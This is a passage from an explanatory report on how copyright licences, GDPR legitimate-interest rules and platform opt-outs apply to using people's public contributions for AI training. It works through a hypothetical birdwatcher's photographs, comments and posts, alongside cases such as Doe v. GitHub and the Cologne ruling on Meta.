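
People who want to comply may find it hard to get an answer. The developer wrote that he had emailed staff many times over the previous month without a reply. On a help page modified in March 2025, iNaturalist says that it can't determine whether a particular use follows a licence, and recommends a lawyer. This is sensible for a small organisation that doesn't own the pictures, but as a result the ban may deter a careful developer with a conservation project more than a company with its own legal department.

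### Stack Overflow's answers

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, gives contributors no choice of licence. Suppose Ana answers a question there about plotting bird records on a map and includes a ten-line script. Her answer is licensed under CC BY-SA 4.0, as new contributions to the site have been since May 2018. Anyone may use it commercially, so the arguments are about credit and share-alike.

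A developer can meet a loose version of the credit requirement. The Creative Commons primer suggests that a link to the source of the training dataset could be enough, and the licence gives this some support by allowing credit in any reasonable manner that suits the medium. But the link would credit Stack Overflow, not Ana, and a reader could hardly find her name among millions of answers.

Crediting contributors for a particular output is much harder, because the developer can't tell from the weights that a line of code draws on Ana's work. A retrieval system avoids this problem because it tracks which answer it fetched and can link to it.

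Share-alike raises the question of whether a model is an adaptation of its training material. Under the licence, an adaptation must modify the original in a way that needs copyright permission. A model that has learned only general patterns from Ana's script probably isn't an adaptation. If the model has memorised the script, she has a stronger argument, because the Munich court held in the GEMA case that a model's weights can contain copies of works.

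Even then, share-alike applies only to what a developer shares with the public. A company that publishes its weights might have to release them under CC BY-SA, while a competitor that keeps its weights on its own servers would not. The condition could therefore restrict the developers who share the most, although it is meant to encourage sharing. If the competitor's chatbot reproduced Ana's script almost word for word, however, that output would still need her name and the same licence.

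Share-alike licences can also conflict when sources are combined. CC BY-SA requires an adaptation to carry that same licence, while CC BY-NC-SA requires an adaptation to carry a licence that forbids commercial use. If a model counted as an adaptation of works under both, no single licence could satisfy them. A developer could avoid the conflict by training only on works with compatible licences, but a model trained on the general web draws on too many sources for that.

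Companies that buy access from Stack Overflow may be able to rely on a separate permission in its terms, although some members protested when the site announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024. Everyone else can credit contributors when an AI system retrieves a post or produces a recognisable copy of one. For what a model has learned more generally, the licence probably requires no more than a link to the source, if it applies at all.

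### *Doe v. GitHub*

In November 2022 several anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI, claiming that Copilot, an AI tool that writes code, left out the credit that licences require. GitHub is the largest hosting service for open-source software, whose authors publish the code for others to use. Much of that code has a licence that requires anyone who copies it to include the author's name, a copyright notice and the licence itself. GitHub and OpenAI trained Copilot on billions of lines of public code.

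The programmers based their case on the missing notices rather than on the training itself. Skadden (2023), a law firm, explained that open-source licences generally do not restrict how people use the code, so the programmers would find it harder than the owner of a proprietary program to argue that training infringed their rights. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law of 1998, forbids people to remove or alter "copyright management information", such as an author's name or the terms of a licence, if they know or should know that this will help someone infringe copyright. The programmers gave examples in which Copilot had reproduced their code "essentially verbatim" without the notices.

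The federal appeals court for California and other western states rejected this claim in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* on 16 September 2026. Writing for the court, Judge Miller (2026) accepted that the programmers had the right to sue because they faced a substantial risk of harm. But he held that Copilot had created new works that never contained the notices, rather than removing anything from a copy of the programmers' code.

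This follows the wording of the law, since nobody can remove a name from a text that never had one. It is still uncomfortable for authors, because someone who copies Ana's script and deletes her name may break the law, while a model that produces the same ten lines without her name may not, even though she loses the same credit. The court left some room for such cases. According to CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), it recognised that similarity between two works can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed the information.

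The court did not decide whether the training was fair use. The programmers had also argued that the companies stripped notices from the code while preparing it for training, but the court refused to consider this because the programmers had not properly preserved the argument. CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting the companies, therefore exaggerated when it announced that the court had saved AI training.

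The argument about preparation could matter more to Ana than the one the court decided. Software that extracts the main text of a web page may keep her comment and discard the username beside it. In November 2024 a federal judge in New York let The Intercept, a news site, pursue a similar claim that OpenAI had removed such information from its articles before training. Ana would still have to show that the developer removed her name intentionally and had reason to know that this would aid copyright infringement. She would struggle to identify any infringement if the training was fair use.

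The programmers also have two claims for breach of contract, which were not part of the appeal. One is against all the defendants for allegedly violating open-source licences, and the other is against GitHub alone for allegedly selling licensed material. National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* reported that the trial court had declined to dismiss the claims over the licences. If the programmers prove that Copilot's makers accepted the licences as contracts, the companies might owe them credit even where copyright law would not require permission.

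Ana could not easily use that argument for her photograph or her Stack Overflow answer. The Creative Commons licence states that it does not apply where a copyright exception covers the use, so a developer whose use is fair use cannot breach it. Many open-source licences have no such clause.

### CC signals

Creative Commons has considered adding AI conditions to its licences, but has decided against it for now. It designed the licences to cover only copyright and related rights, so they can't restrict uses that copyright leaves free. It also worries that new conditions could make the licences less standardised. People can reuse a CC BY photograph without consulting a lawyer because every CC BY licence of the same version has the same terms.

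Its alternative is CC signals, a set of statements about how AI developers should treat a collection of works. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the first draft, published in June 2025, had four signals, and people could apply up to two of them to a file. One asked developers to give credit, at a minimum by citing the training dataset, and asked that a chatbot link to any work it used in an answer. The other three asked developers to support whoever maintained the collection, to support the wider community that produced it, or to make the resulting AI system open.

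The draft relied on developers to respect these requests voluntarily. Creative Commons asked for comments and began pilot projects, and in December 2025 it still described the aim as helping people express how they wanted AI developers to use their work (Creative Commons, 2025). By April 2026 it had concluded that this was not enough. In its update, it reported that the people it consulted had consistently said that "preference signals without enforcement do not meaningfully shift power".

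Creative Commons is now working on a tool with more legal force, which it calls the first CC Signals legal tool. It refined the tool with other open knowledge organisations at a meeting in Chicago on 2 and 3 November 2026, and plans to release an early (alpha) version for public testing in early 2027. Ana can't use the tool yet, and iNaturalist would have to adopt it before it appeared in her settings.

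A legal tool will face the same difficulty as the licences, because a developer who needs no permission has no obvious reason to accept the tool's conditions. It might be more effective in the EU, where a signal that software can read might serve as a reservation against text and data mining. Ana could then offer to lift the reservation for developers who give credit. In the United States, Creative Commons would need to give developers another reason to agree, such as access to a collection they can't get elsewhere.

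Supporters of open licences disagree about trying to control uses that copyright does not cover. According to the April update, some regard any such attempt as a betrayal of the movement, while others think it essential. There is a good argument against such controls, since the freedom to analyse published works also benefits researchers and archives. But placing conditions on use is better than losing access to the work, if contributors would otherwise stop posting or sites would close their pages.

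### Ana's options

The table compares what each licence would do for Ana's chiffchaff photograph on iNaturalist. It assumes the university is doing non-commercial research, and the company and the scraper are training commercial models in the United States or the EU. "Disputed: terms" means the answer depends on whether iNaturalist's ban binds the developer. "Disputed: exception" means her licence bars the use, but fair use or the EU mining exception may allow it.

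| Licence | iNaturalist | A university | A company using the open dataset | A scraper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Allowed | Allowed | Disputed: terms | Disputed: terms |
| CC BY | Allowed | Allowed, with credit if it shares the picture | Disputed: terms | Disputed: terms |
| CC BY-SA | Allowed | Allowed, but disputed whether a published model needs the same licence | Disputed: terms and share-alike | Disputed: terms and share-alike |
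| CC BY-NC | Allowed | Allowed | Disputed: exception and terms | Disputed: exception and terms |
| All rights reserved | Disputed: terms or exception | Allowed in the EU under the research exception; disputed in the US | Barred from new exports, which omit the picture; older copies keep their old licence | Disputed: exception and terms |

iNaturalist's own position is less certain for a photograph with all rights reserved, because it then has to rely on the separate permission that Ana gave it in the terms. In the July 2023 version, that permission is "solely" for displaying, distributing and promoting her observations and the site. A classifier that suggests names for other people's birds does not fit those words easily. iNaturalist has told members, in a notice about changes to its privacy policy and terms, that it trains machine learning models on the data they contribute. Telling them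 is not the same as obtaining a copyright licence, although the site might also have a good fair use argument.

The effect of a licence also depends on the country. For commercial training, the choice between CC BY and CC BY-NC would normally matter more in the United Kingdom than in Japan, where it would usually make no difference.

A strict licence mostly affects people who check it. GBIF would refuse the picture and a museum might leave it out of an exhibition, while a scraper might collect it without checking the licence. Ana can reduce this effect by keeping CC BY-NC and giving individual permissions, because she can still let a particular company use the photograph commercially. Individual permission isn't enough for Wikipedia, which wants pictures that anyone can reuse for any purpose. If Ana wants her chiffchaff to illustrate an article there, she has to allow commercial use by everyone,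 including AI companies.

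## When data protection law allows training without consent

A licence on Ana's photograph covers copying the picture, but not the use of information about Ana, such as where she was one spring morning. Even CC0 would not count as her consent to that use. Suppose she lives in Germany, where the GDPR applies. The GDPR covers companies based in the EU and foreign companies that offer services to people there, and it requires them to have one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Consent is one, but AI developers usually rely on another, legitimate interest. This ground lets a company use personal data without consent if it needs the data for a legitimate purpose and the person's interests do not outweigh that purpose.

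### When a contribution is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Ana can be identifiable even if she doesn't use her real name, as long as someone could reasonably connect her username with her, perhaps because she uses the same one on a site that shows her face.

In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers were personal data because they reflected his knowledge and reasoning. Ana's explanation of leg colour is therefore probably personal data as long as her username appears beside it, although it reveals very little about her.

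Her observations reveal more. A stranger would learn almost nothing about her from one record of a chiffchaff in a wood, but could probably work out from 800 records with dates and times which neighbourhood she lives in, when she usually walks and when she is on holiday. If Ana mentions in a comment that she has kept to the flat path since her hip operation, she has also published information about her health.

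Copyright and data protection law protect almost opposite parts of what she posts.

| Part of the contribution | Copyright | Data protection |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph of the bird | Probably protected | Weak interest, mainly through her account name |
| The date and place | Not protected | Strong interest once there are many records |
| The explanation of leg colour | Wording probably protected | Weak interest, through her account name |
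| The remark about her hip | Probably too short to protect | Strong interest, because it concerns health |

A developer can therefore have a valid defence to a copyright claim, such as fair use, and still break data protection law, including the GDPR.

Deleting the username from a dataset helps, but may not make the data anonymous. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, adopted guidelines on when data is anonymous. According to the Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026), the assessment depends on whether someone could single out a record, link it to other data or infer something about an individual. Ana's exact sentences are easy to link, because anyone who searches for them will find the page with her username on it. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), which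 the new guidelines take into account, the Court of Justice held that data without names can be personal for an organisation that can restore the names, but not for a recipient that has no reasonable way to do so.

### The three steps of legitimate interest

The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), finalised on 10 November 2026, require a company that relies on legitimate interest as its legal ground to pass three tests and document its reasoning before it starts. The EDPB says this ground is not a last resort, but that companies should not choose it automatically because it seems less demanding than the others.

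The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) apply the tests to companies that scrape other people's websites. They are a draft that was open for comments until 30 October. Under the draft, neither publishing something on an open page nor the absence of a robots.txt file counts as consent to scraping. Suppose a company wants to train a general chatbot on the page with Ana's comment.

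The first step requires the company's purpose to be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. This is easy to meet, since the EDPB gives developing a conversational assistant as an example of a legitimate interest, and the Court of Justice held in 2024 that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate. A company that hasn't yet decided what its model is for should at least state whether its aim is commercial, public or scientific.

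The second step is necessity, which requires the company to show that using the data will serve the purpose and that no less intrusive method would work equally well. A chatbot can learn from Ana's paragraph how people explain bird identification, but it doesn't need her username or the coordinates of the wood. The EDPB's draft advises developers to filter out location data they don't need, narrow what they collect, and consider using artificial data instead. A model like iNaturalist's Geomodel does need locations, since it predicts where species occur, but it doesn't need the observers' names.

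The third step is to weigh the company's interest against Ana's. Her explanation is harmless and she chose to make it public, which favours the company. Her interest in controlling information about herself weighs against it, as does the difficulty of removing anything from a trained model. The EDPB is also concerned that indiscriminate collection makes people feel watched and leads them to censor themselves. That risk seems remote when someone describes a warbler's legs, but real when they write about an employer or an illness.

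Much depends on what Ana could reasonably expect. In the draft's first example, users can expect AI developers to collect their posts because the platform is freely accessible, does not prohibit scraping and warns them that scraping may happen. In the second, users cannot expect this because the platform blocks crawlers with robots.txt, tests for human visitors and states that it does not allow AI development with users' data. iNaturalist's ban on commercial AI training could therefore help Ana against a company that never accepted the site's terms and so could not have broken them. The ban might count for less without the technical barriers.

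Reddit's users accept an agreement that mentions AI training, so they can hardly be surprised when a licensed company such as Google trains on their new posts. They have less reason to expect training by a scraper that Reddit is suing. Training on a comment from 2016 is even harder for a developer to defend.

Relying on people's expectations is somewhat circular, because people come to expect scraping as it becomes more common. The EDPB limits this effect by holding that a company cannot create a reasonable expectation merely by issuing a notice. Even so, platforms that warn people most clearly may weaken those people's objections.

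If the balance goes against the company, it can try to change the result with safeguards beyond what the law requires. It could exclude sensitive sites, remove duplicates to reduce memorisation, or let people object before collection begins. In one EDPB example, a developer trains a text model only on pages whose authors clearly made them public, protects against memorisation, publishes a list of sources and respects copyright reservations. The EDPB considers that the balance would generally favour this developer, so a copyright reservation can affect the outcome under data protection law too.

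Ana's paragraph would probably pass all three steps if the company removed her name and took precautions like these. Her location history probably would not, because the company doesn't need it to build a chatbot.

### A post in a health forum

Suppose Ana also writes in a public forum for people with epilepsy that a recent seizure has stopped her from driving to her favourite reserve. The GDPR prohibits the use of "special categories" of data, which include data about health, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Legitimate interest is not one of those exceptions, so the company needs an exception as well as a legal ground.

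It might argue that Ana "manifestly" made the information public, which is one of the exceptions. The Court of Justice read this exception narrowly in *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a dispute with Germany's competition authority. The court asked whether the person had intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. Someone who writes under a pseudonym among fellow patients may know that strangers can read the page and still not intend to address them.

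The same judgment sets a more drastic rule for companies that collect sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when collecting them. If even one item is sensitive and no exception applies to it, the prohibition covers the whole collection. Read literally, this rule would make almost every dataset scraped from the open web unlawful.

In its draft, the EDPB looks for a way to limit the prohibition in *GC and Others* (2019), a case about search engines. The Court applied the prohibition to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice meant after someone asked it to remove a link. The EDPB suggests that similar reasoning may protect an AI developer that collects sensitive data incidentally, despite real efforts to avoid it. The developer would have to filter out sensitive data before collection, delete any it finds afterwards,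 test whether people can extract it from the model, and block it in the model's answers.

This approach would treat Ana's two health details differently. A developer could miss her remark about the hip operation despite careful filtering, because it appears in a thread about warblers. But a developer that put the epilepsy forum on its list of sources would know it was collecting health data, so it could not call the collection incidental.

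The comparison with search engines is strained because a search engine can remove a link within days of a valid request, while a developer generally has no equivalent way to remove a fact from a model's weights. The EDPB warns that the search engine ruling applies only to similar activities in similar circumstances and is not a general exemption. But without some allowance of this kind, developers could hardly train on the open web in Europe, and regulators have shown no wish to enforce that result.

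### The right to object

If a company relies on legitimate interest, Ana can object at any time for reasons specific to her situation. The company must then stop using her data unless it shows that it has compelling grounds that override her interests, or that it needs the data for a legal claim. It normally has a month to respond. While it considers her objection, she can require it to do little more than store the data.

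A successful objection also gives her a right to have the data erased, so the company should leave her comment out of its datasets and future training. The objection does not make earlier training unlawful if it was lawful when it took place. The company may also have to act on a model it has already trained, depending partly on whether the model still contains personal data.

"Particular situation" means that Ana may have to give a reason. A woman with a violent former partner has an obvious reason to keep her location history out of a dataset, whereas a general dislike of AI is a weaker one. Platforms can offer a form that asks for no reason, which is more than the law requires. If they offer it before training starts, the EDPB counts it as a safeguard that can help a company pass the third step.

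To object, Ana has to know that a company has her data. The GDPR normally requires companies to tell people, unless this would take disproportionate effort. In the EDPB's examples, a developer that scrapes up to 20 years of posts without direct identifiers can publish a notice on its own website instead. But a developer that fine-tunes a model on the discussions of 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses, has to inform each of them. Ana's comment is far more likely to be in the first kind of dataset, and she is unlikely to see a notice on the website of a company she has never heard of.

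Privacy measures can also make it harder to object. If a developer has removed the usernames from comments, it can tell a commenter who objects that it doesn't know which ones are hers. She would then have to identify herself and point to her posts, which would give the company more information about her when she wanted it to have less.

### X, Grok and Opinion 28/2024

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are there. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X had not asked users before switching on a setting that allowed this. X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and the case ended on 4 September when X made that commitment permanent.

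On the same day, the Irish regulator asked the EDPB for a common European position. The EDPB responded with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted on 17 December. The opinion guides national regulators and does not decide any company's case.

The regulator had asked whether a model trained on personal data is itself free of personal data. The EDPB answered that it isn't always, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in the weights. It rejected some companies' argument that models never contain personal data because weights are only numbers. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining that data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge each model individually, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

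iNaturalist's image classifier would probably qualify with respect to Ana, because it returns only species names and scores. A chatbot that answered a question about her username by describing her walks would not. As in the GEMA case over song lyrics, it matters what people can get back out of the model.

The EDPB confirmed that developers can rely on legitimate interest to train and run a model if they meet the three-step test. It declined to approve or condemn AI training in general, and it gave developers no assurance that any particular dataset would meet the test.

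The last question was what happens to a model that was trained unlawfully. Suppose a company breaks the GDPR by training an identification assistant on Ana's comments and location history.

If the model still contains personal data and the same company runs it, regulators must decide case by case how far the original breach affects the later use. If another company takes over the model, regulators should check whether that company looked into where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had already found a breach. A museum that licenses the assistant could therefore get into trouble with regulators if it doesn't make these checks.

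If the developer makes the model genuinely anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the earlier breach should not affect its later use. This is logical because the law regulates personal data, but it could reward a company that trains a model unlawfully and anonymises it afterwards. The threat of penalties weakens that incentive, since regulators can fine the company for the original breach and, according to the opinion, order the erasure of the dataset or even the model.

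In April 2025 the Irish regulator opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts from people in Europe to train Grok's language models. The inquiry is broader than the settlement, which covered one batch of data and involved no ruling on whether the training was legal. The regulator had announced no decision on training by February 2026, when it opened a separate inquiry into sexualised images made with Grok.

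### The Cologne ruling on Meta

A German court considered the question of legality sooner. Meta had announced that from 27 May 2025 it would train its models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction, which the court refused on 23 May.

The court went through the same three steps. It found that training AI was a legitimate purpose, and that no milder method would have worked as well because Meta needed large amounts of data that it could not reliably and completely anonymise. When it weighed the interests, the court relied partly on Opinion 28/2024 and counted several precautions in Meta's favour. Meta would use only public posts, which search engines could also find. It had announced the plan in 2024 and notified people through its apps. Users could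 object or make their posts private, and the training data would not contain direct identifiers such as names and email addresses attached to the posts.

The court accepted that the data would include sensitive information and posts about other people, including children, but it refused to treat the whole dataset as unlawful. As in the search engine case, it reasoned that the ban on using sensitive data about third parties would take effect once the person concerned asked for the data to be removed.

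The consumer association still considered the training highly problematic. Noyb, a privacy group in Vienna led by the lawyer Max Schrems, had argued before the ruling that Meta should ask for consent. It suggested that Meta would have enough European data even if only a tenth of its users agreed. That is a good challenge to the second step, because the court largely assumed that Meta needed a very large dataset. Meta could answer that users who consent would differ from those who don't, but it would have to show that this difference makes the model worse.

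The ruling is weaker on sensitive data because it makes protection depend on a request. If someone writes in a public post that a friend is ill, the friend may have no Meta account and may never learn that the post exists, which leaves her with almost no protection.

The Cologne court ruled after a quick, provisional review in urgent proceedings, and its decision does not settle the law for other courts. The decision also helps Meta more than it helps a scraper, because Meta could notify its users through an app they open every day. A company that copied Ana's comment from a bird forum has no such channel, so if it cited the decision, it would be relying on notices it never sent.

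### The proposed Article 88 bis

EU governments now want to settle part of this argument in the GDPR itself, by adding an article on the use of personal data by AI. The European Commission proposed the article in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, explicitly opposed it in a draft of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October the member states adopted a negotiating position that includes the article, numbered 88 bis.

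Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, sets out what the Council's text contains:

- Companies could process personal data to develop and run AI systems and models on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The existing test would continue to apply, including the weighing of interests.
- Safeguards and the right to object would apply to all such processing, whatever its legal ground.
- Sensitive data could be present in training data only incidentally and as a residue. A company that found some would have to delete it. If this was technically impossible, it would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

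Another new article would treat data without names as non-personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people it describes. The definition of personal data would not change.

Noyb calls the plan a "digital expropriation". Noyb's *AI*, published on 23 October, argues that the plan would let companies use almost any personal data "in the context of AI", including decades-old posts and data about people who were never their customers. It also dismisses the safeguards as empty, because the duties the plan refers to, including the right to object, would apply anyway.

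noyb is largely right about the safeguards. Ana can already object to training based on legitimate interest, so the reference gives her nothing new in the case that matters most to her. The group's claim that such processing would "automatically" be lawful goes too far if interests must still be weighed, as Cornelißen reads the text. But lawmakers rarely add an article without intending to change something. A company could argue that they named AI because they meant the company's interest to prevail in ordinary cases, and a court might agree.

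The governments present the package as simplification. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne as saying the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". The law firm Noerr makes a better argument for the article itself. Its *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, written when the Council still planned to drop the article, welcomed the Commission's version as a way to reduce legal uncertainty and called reliance on consent barely workable in practice. Developers do need to know where they stand, but the article would settle only the easier question of whether they can rely on legitimate interest in principle, which regulators and at least one court already accept. The disputes are about necessity, expectations and sensitive data in particular datasets.

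Some governments were not persuaded. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify their use of real data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR should not single out one technology. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany had pushed for looser rules, including an exemption from the GDPR for certain companies, non-profits and individuals, and noyb counts it among the supporters of the AI article, so its vote was not a defence of people like Ana.

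Opposition has also come from inside industry. In a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without prior consent (reported in Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*). The sample is small and covers one sector, but the proposal is supposed to simplify these professionals' work.

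The article is not law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and it can negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission only after that. Its two lead negotiators disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, told an audience that she would accept no compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, from the centre-right, wants real deregulation and believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. In early October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments.

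### Brazil and the United States

Brazil's data protection law also recognises legitimate interest, but its regulator, the ANPD, was quicker to intervene. On 2 July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI or face a fine of 50,000 reais a day. It provisionally found that Meta had relied on an unsuitable legal ground, given people too little information, made objecting too difficult and failed to protect children's data. In its view, people who had posted for friends and family had not expected this use.

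The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August, less than two months after issuing it. Meta had agreed to notify people by email and in its apps, simplify its objection form and open the form to people without accounts. It also agreed not to train on the data of under-18s until the ANPD reached a final decision. Meta could still train on adults' public posts unless they objected.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. About 20 states have passed their own, but these typically exclude "publicly available" information. In California this includes information that a business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made available to the general public. If Ana lived there, the law would probably not cover her comment, username or record of the chiffchaff once she had posted them on an open page. Even Washington's 2023 law on health data excludes publicly available information, so it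 might not protect the post about her seizure either.

Some narrower laws still apply. Illinois, for example, requires companies to get consent before they collect scans of people's faces, and posting a photograph on a public page does not by itself remove that duty. This law would help someone who appears in a picture, but not someone who photographs birds. In most of the country, a developer could lawfully ignore Ana's request to leave her public comment out of its training data, unless it had promised otherwise.

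## What an opt-out does

Some companies do promise otherwise, usually by offering an opt-out. With an opt-out, a company uses people's data unless they refuse, whereas an opt-in requires it to get their agreement first. "Opt-out" can mean an account setting, a legal objection, a signal on a website or a request to remove something from a dataset, and these work very differently. Ana could complete one correctly, and a developer could still collect her comment by a route it does not cover.

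| Kind of opt-out | Who can use it | Who has to follow it | Does it reach past training? | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account setting | The account holder | The platform, and its partners if it passes the choice on | Only if the platform says so | Normally only the platform |
| Legal objection | The person the data is about, where the law gives that right | The company that receives it | It can, for example to retrieval | A regulator, which can demand the company's records |
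| Website signal | Whoever runs the website | Crawlers that choose to obey, and in the EU developers who rely on the general mining exception | Depends on which crawlers or uses it names | The website can see visits, but not later uses |
| Removal from a dataset | Anyone the dataset's maintainers allow to ask | The maintainers, and downloaders if the terms require it | Yes, for every use of later versions | Anyone, if the dataset is public |

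None of them changes a model that already exists, except for a few that developers have built so that people can withdraw data later.

### Account settings

LinkedIn has one of the better documented opt-out settings. It trained generative models on US members' data first. After almost a year of discussions with regulators, it extended the training to the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK, Canada and Hong Kong, according to Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Returns to Training AI Models on EU and UK Users’ Data* (2025). Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD (2025), told users that the training would begin on 3 November 2025 and cover their profile details and public posts.

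LinkedIn's "Data for Generative AI Improvement" setting is on until a member turns it off. TechRadar's *LinkedIn set to expand AI training on user profiles* warns that turning it off does not remove information LinkedIn has already gathered for training. A member who turned it off before the start date is therefore better protected than one who did so a year later.

The setting is also limited to models that generate content. LinkedIn has a separate objection form for other kinds of AI, as Tech.co's *How to Stop LinkedIn From Using Your Data* explains. If Ana describes her bird survey in a LinkedIn post and turns the setting off, LinkedIn could still use the post to train a model that ranks posts in other people's feeds. To object to that use, she would have to find and send the form as well.

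The setting also covers more than members might expect. *LinkedIn shares data with Microsoft and its subsidiaries to train AI models* (Sifaoui, Naidu and Schneider, 2025) compares the regional versions of LinkedIn's new privacy policy. Under the UK version, LinkedIn may use the data to "train, fine-tune, and evaluate" Microsoft's AI models, so a British member who leaves the setting on also allows their data to be used to train another company's models.

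Many of the settings that people find when they look for an AI opt-out do not cover contributions. Many AI tools collect data on how people interact with them by default, according to *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A switch in a chatbot's menu typically covers those interactions. If Ana turns off training in ChatGPT, OpenAI should stop training on what she types there, but it still receives her comment on Reddit through its agreement with Reddit. Meta trains on public posts and public comments as well as conversations with its assistant, but not on the content of private messages, according to the technology site Built In.

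### What the platforms offer

The table covers only public contributions. Each row gives the date of its source, whether terms, a help page or an announcement, because platforms can change these arrangements at short notice. People in the EU and UK may still have a legal right to object where a platform has no AI setting.

| Platform | Default for public contributions | What a contributor can change | Regional differences | Effect on earlier training |
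|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit (July 2026) | Reddit may train on them and license them to others | No AI setting | None | No opt-out to apply |
| Stack Overflow (May 2024) | AI partners get access to questions and answers | No AI setting | None | No opt-out to apply |
| Facebook and Instagram (October 2026) | Meta trains on adults' public posts and comments | Object, or make posts private | EU and UK users get an objection form; US users do not | None; covers future training |
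| LinkedIn (November 2025) | On | Turn off one setting and send one form | Training began later outside the US | None; data already gathered stays |
| X (November 2024) | X trains Grok on public posts and may share them with partners | Turn off a setting, or make the account private | X gave up one batch of European posts from 2024 | None; covers future training |
| GitHub (April 2026) | GitHub has trained Copilot on public code | No setting for public code | None | No opt-out to apply |
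| Tumblr and WordPress.com (February 2024) | Their owner may share public posts with AI partners | Turn on a block for each blog or site | None | The owner planned to ask partners to remove the material |
| Bluesky (March 2025) | Bluesky does not train generative AI on posts, but outsiders can collect them | No setting yet; Bluesky has proposed a signal | None | No opt-out to apply |
| iNaturalist (September 2024) | iNaturalist trains its classifier on photographs | Licences, but no AI setting | None | None; earlier copies keep the old licence |

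Reddit has no opt-out setting because of its user agreement. Online Tech Tips' *Reddit AI Concerns* points out that the agreement's licence automatically applies to everything people post publicly. Reddit also warns in its privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, that public content may appear "in responses provided by an AI chatbot like OpenAI's ChatGPT". A setting that stopped only training would not prevent that use.

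Since April 2026, GitHub has trained AI on what people with individual Copilot plans type into the tool and get back from it, unless they turn this off in their settings. The setting does not cover code they publish in a public repository (the folder that stores a project's files), though someone who opts out may reasonably think that code is protected too.

Automattic, which owns Tumblr and WordPress.com, made the most ambitious commitment when it introduced its block in February 2024. It said it planned to regularly tell its partners who had newly opted out and ask them to remove those users' content from past sources and future training. This is much better than a setting that covers only future posts, but a partner can refuse unless its contract requires it to comply.

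Bluesky, a social network, has promised not to train generative AI on users' posts, but it designed the network so that anyone can read all public posts as they appear. In November 2024 someone published a dataset of one million of these posts, then took it down after users protested. Bluesky's promise could not have prevented this. In March 2025 the company proposed letting users state on their accounts whether others may reuse their posts for generative AI. This would at least express each user's own wishes, but it would work only if outsiders chose to follow them.

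On iNaturalist, Ana has to use her licence settings as a substitute for an opt-out. According to iNaturalist's *What are licenses?*, the licence for observations even covers the record of who posted them. If she changes her default licence, her old photographs will keep the licence they had unless she also ticks a box marked "Update existing", as iNaturalist explained in its 2021 appeal.

### Objection forms

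An objection form lets people exercise their legal right to object under the GDPR. A company cannot abolish that right, although it can move or remove a voluntary setting whenever it likes. If Ana submits the form and nothing happens, she can complain to a regulator, which can order the company to show what it did.

Meta's form shows how opting out can be difficult in practice. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, reported that users on a computer have to open the privacy centre, submit a "privacy rights request", choose Instagram, and then choose a question about objecting. Meta lists its own AI and third parties' use of information as separate options. Two Instagram users described a shorter route on a phone, where Meta asked them to explain their reasons. Both received emails approving their objections.

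Cole could not see the options from the United States. When she used software that made her appear to be in London, the options appeared, but the form returned an error saying it was available only in certain regions. She suspected that Meta checks where someone created the account. If so, a person who opened an account in Chicago and later moved to Berlin could have trouble using the form, even though the GDPR protects people in the EU wherever they opened their accounts.

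Meta emails Ana to say it has accepted her objection, but she cannot look in the training data to check whether her posts are gone. Her objection also covers only her own account. Meta has told users that it may still process information about someone who objects if they appear in another person's public post, so a friend's public photograph of Ana could stay in the dataset.

### Signals on a website

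Robots.txt, which dates from 1994, is a plain text file at a fixed address on a website. Each rule names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it should avoid. To refuse OpenAI's training crawler, the operator writes "User-agent: GPTBot" and, on the next line, "Disallow: /", where the slash means the whole site. OpenAI's search crawler has a different name, so this rule would not stop ChatGPT from finding the site's pages and using them in an answer.

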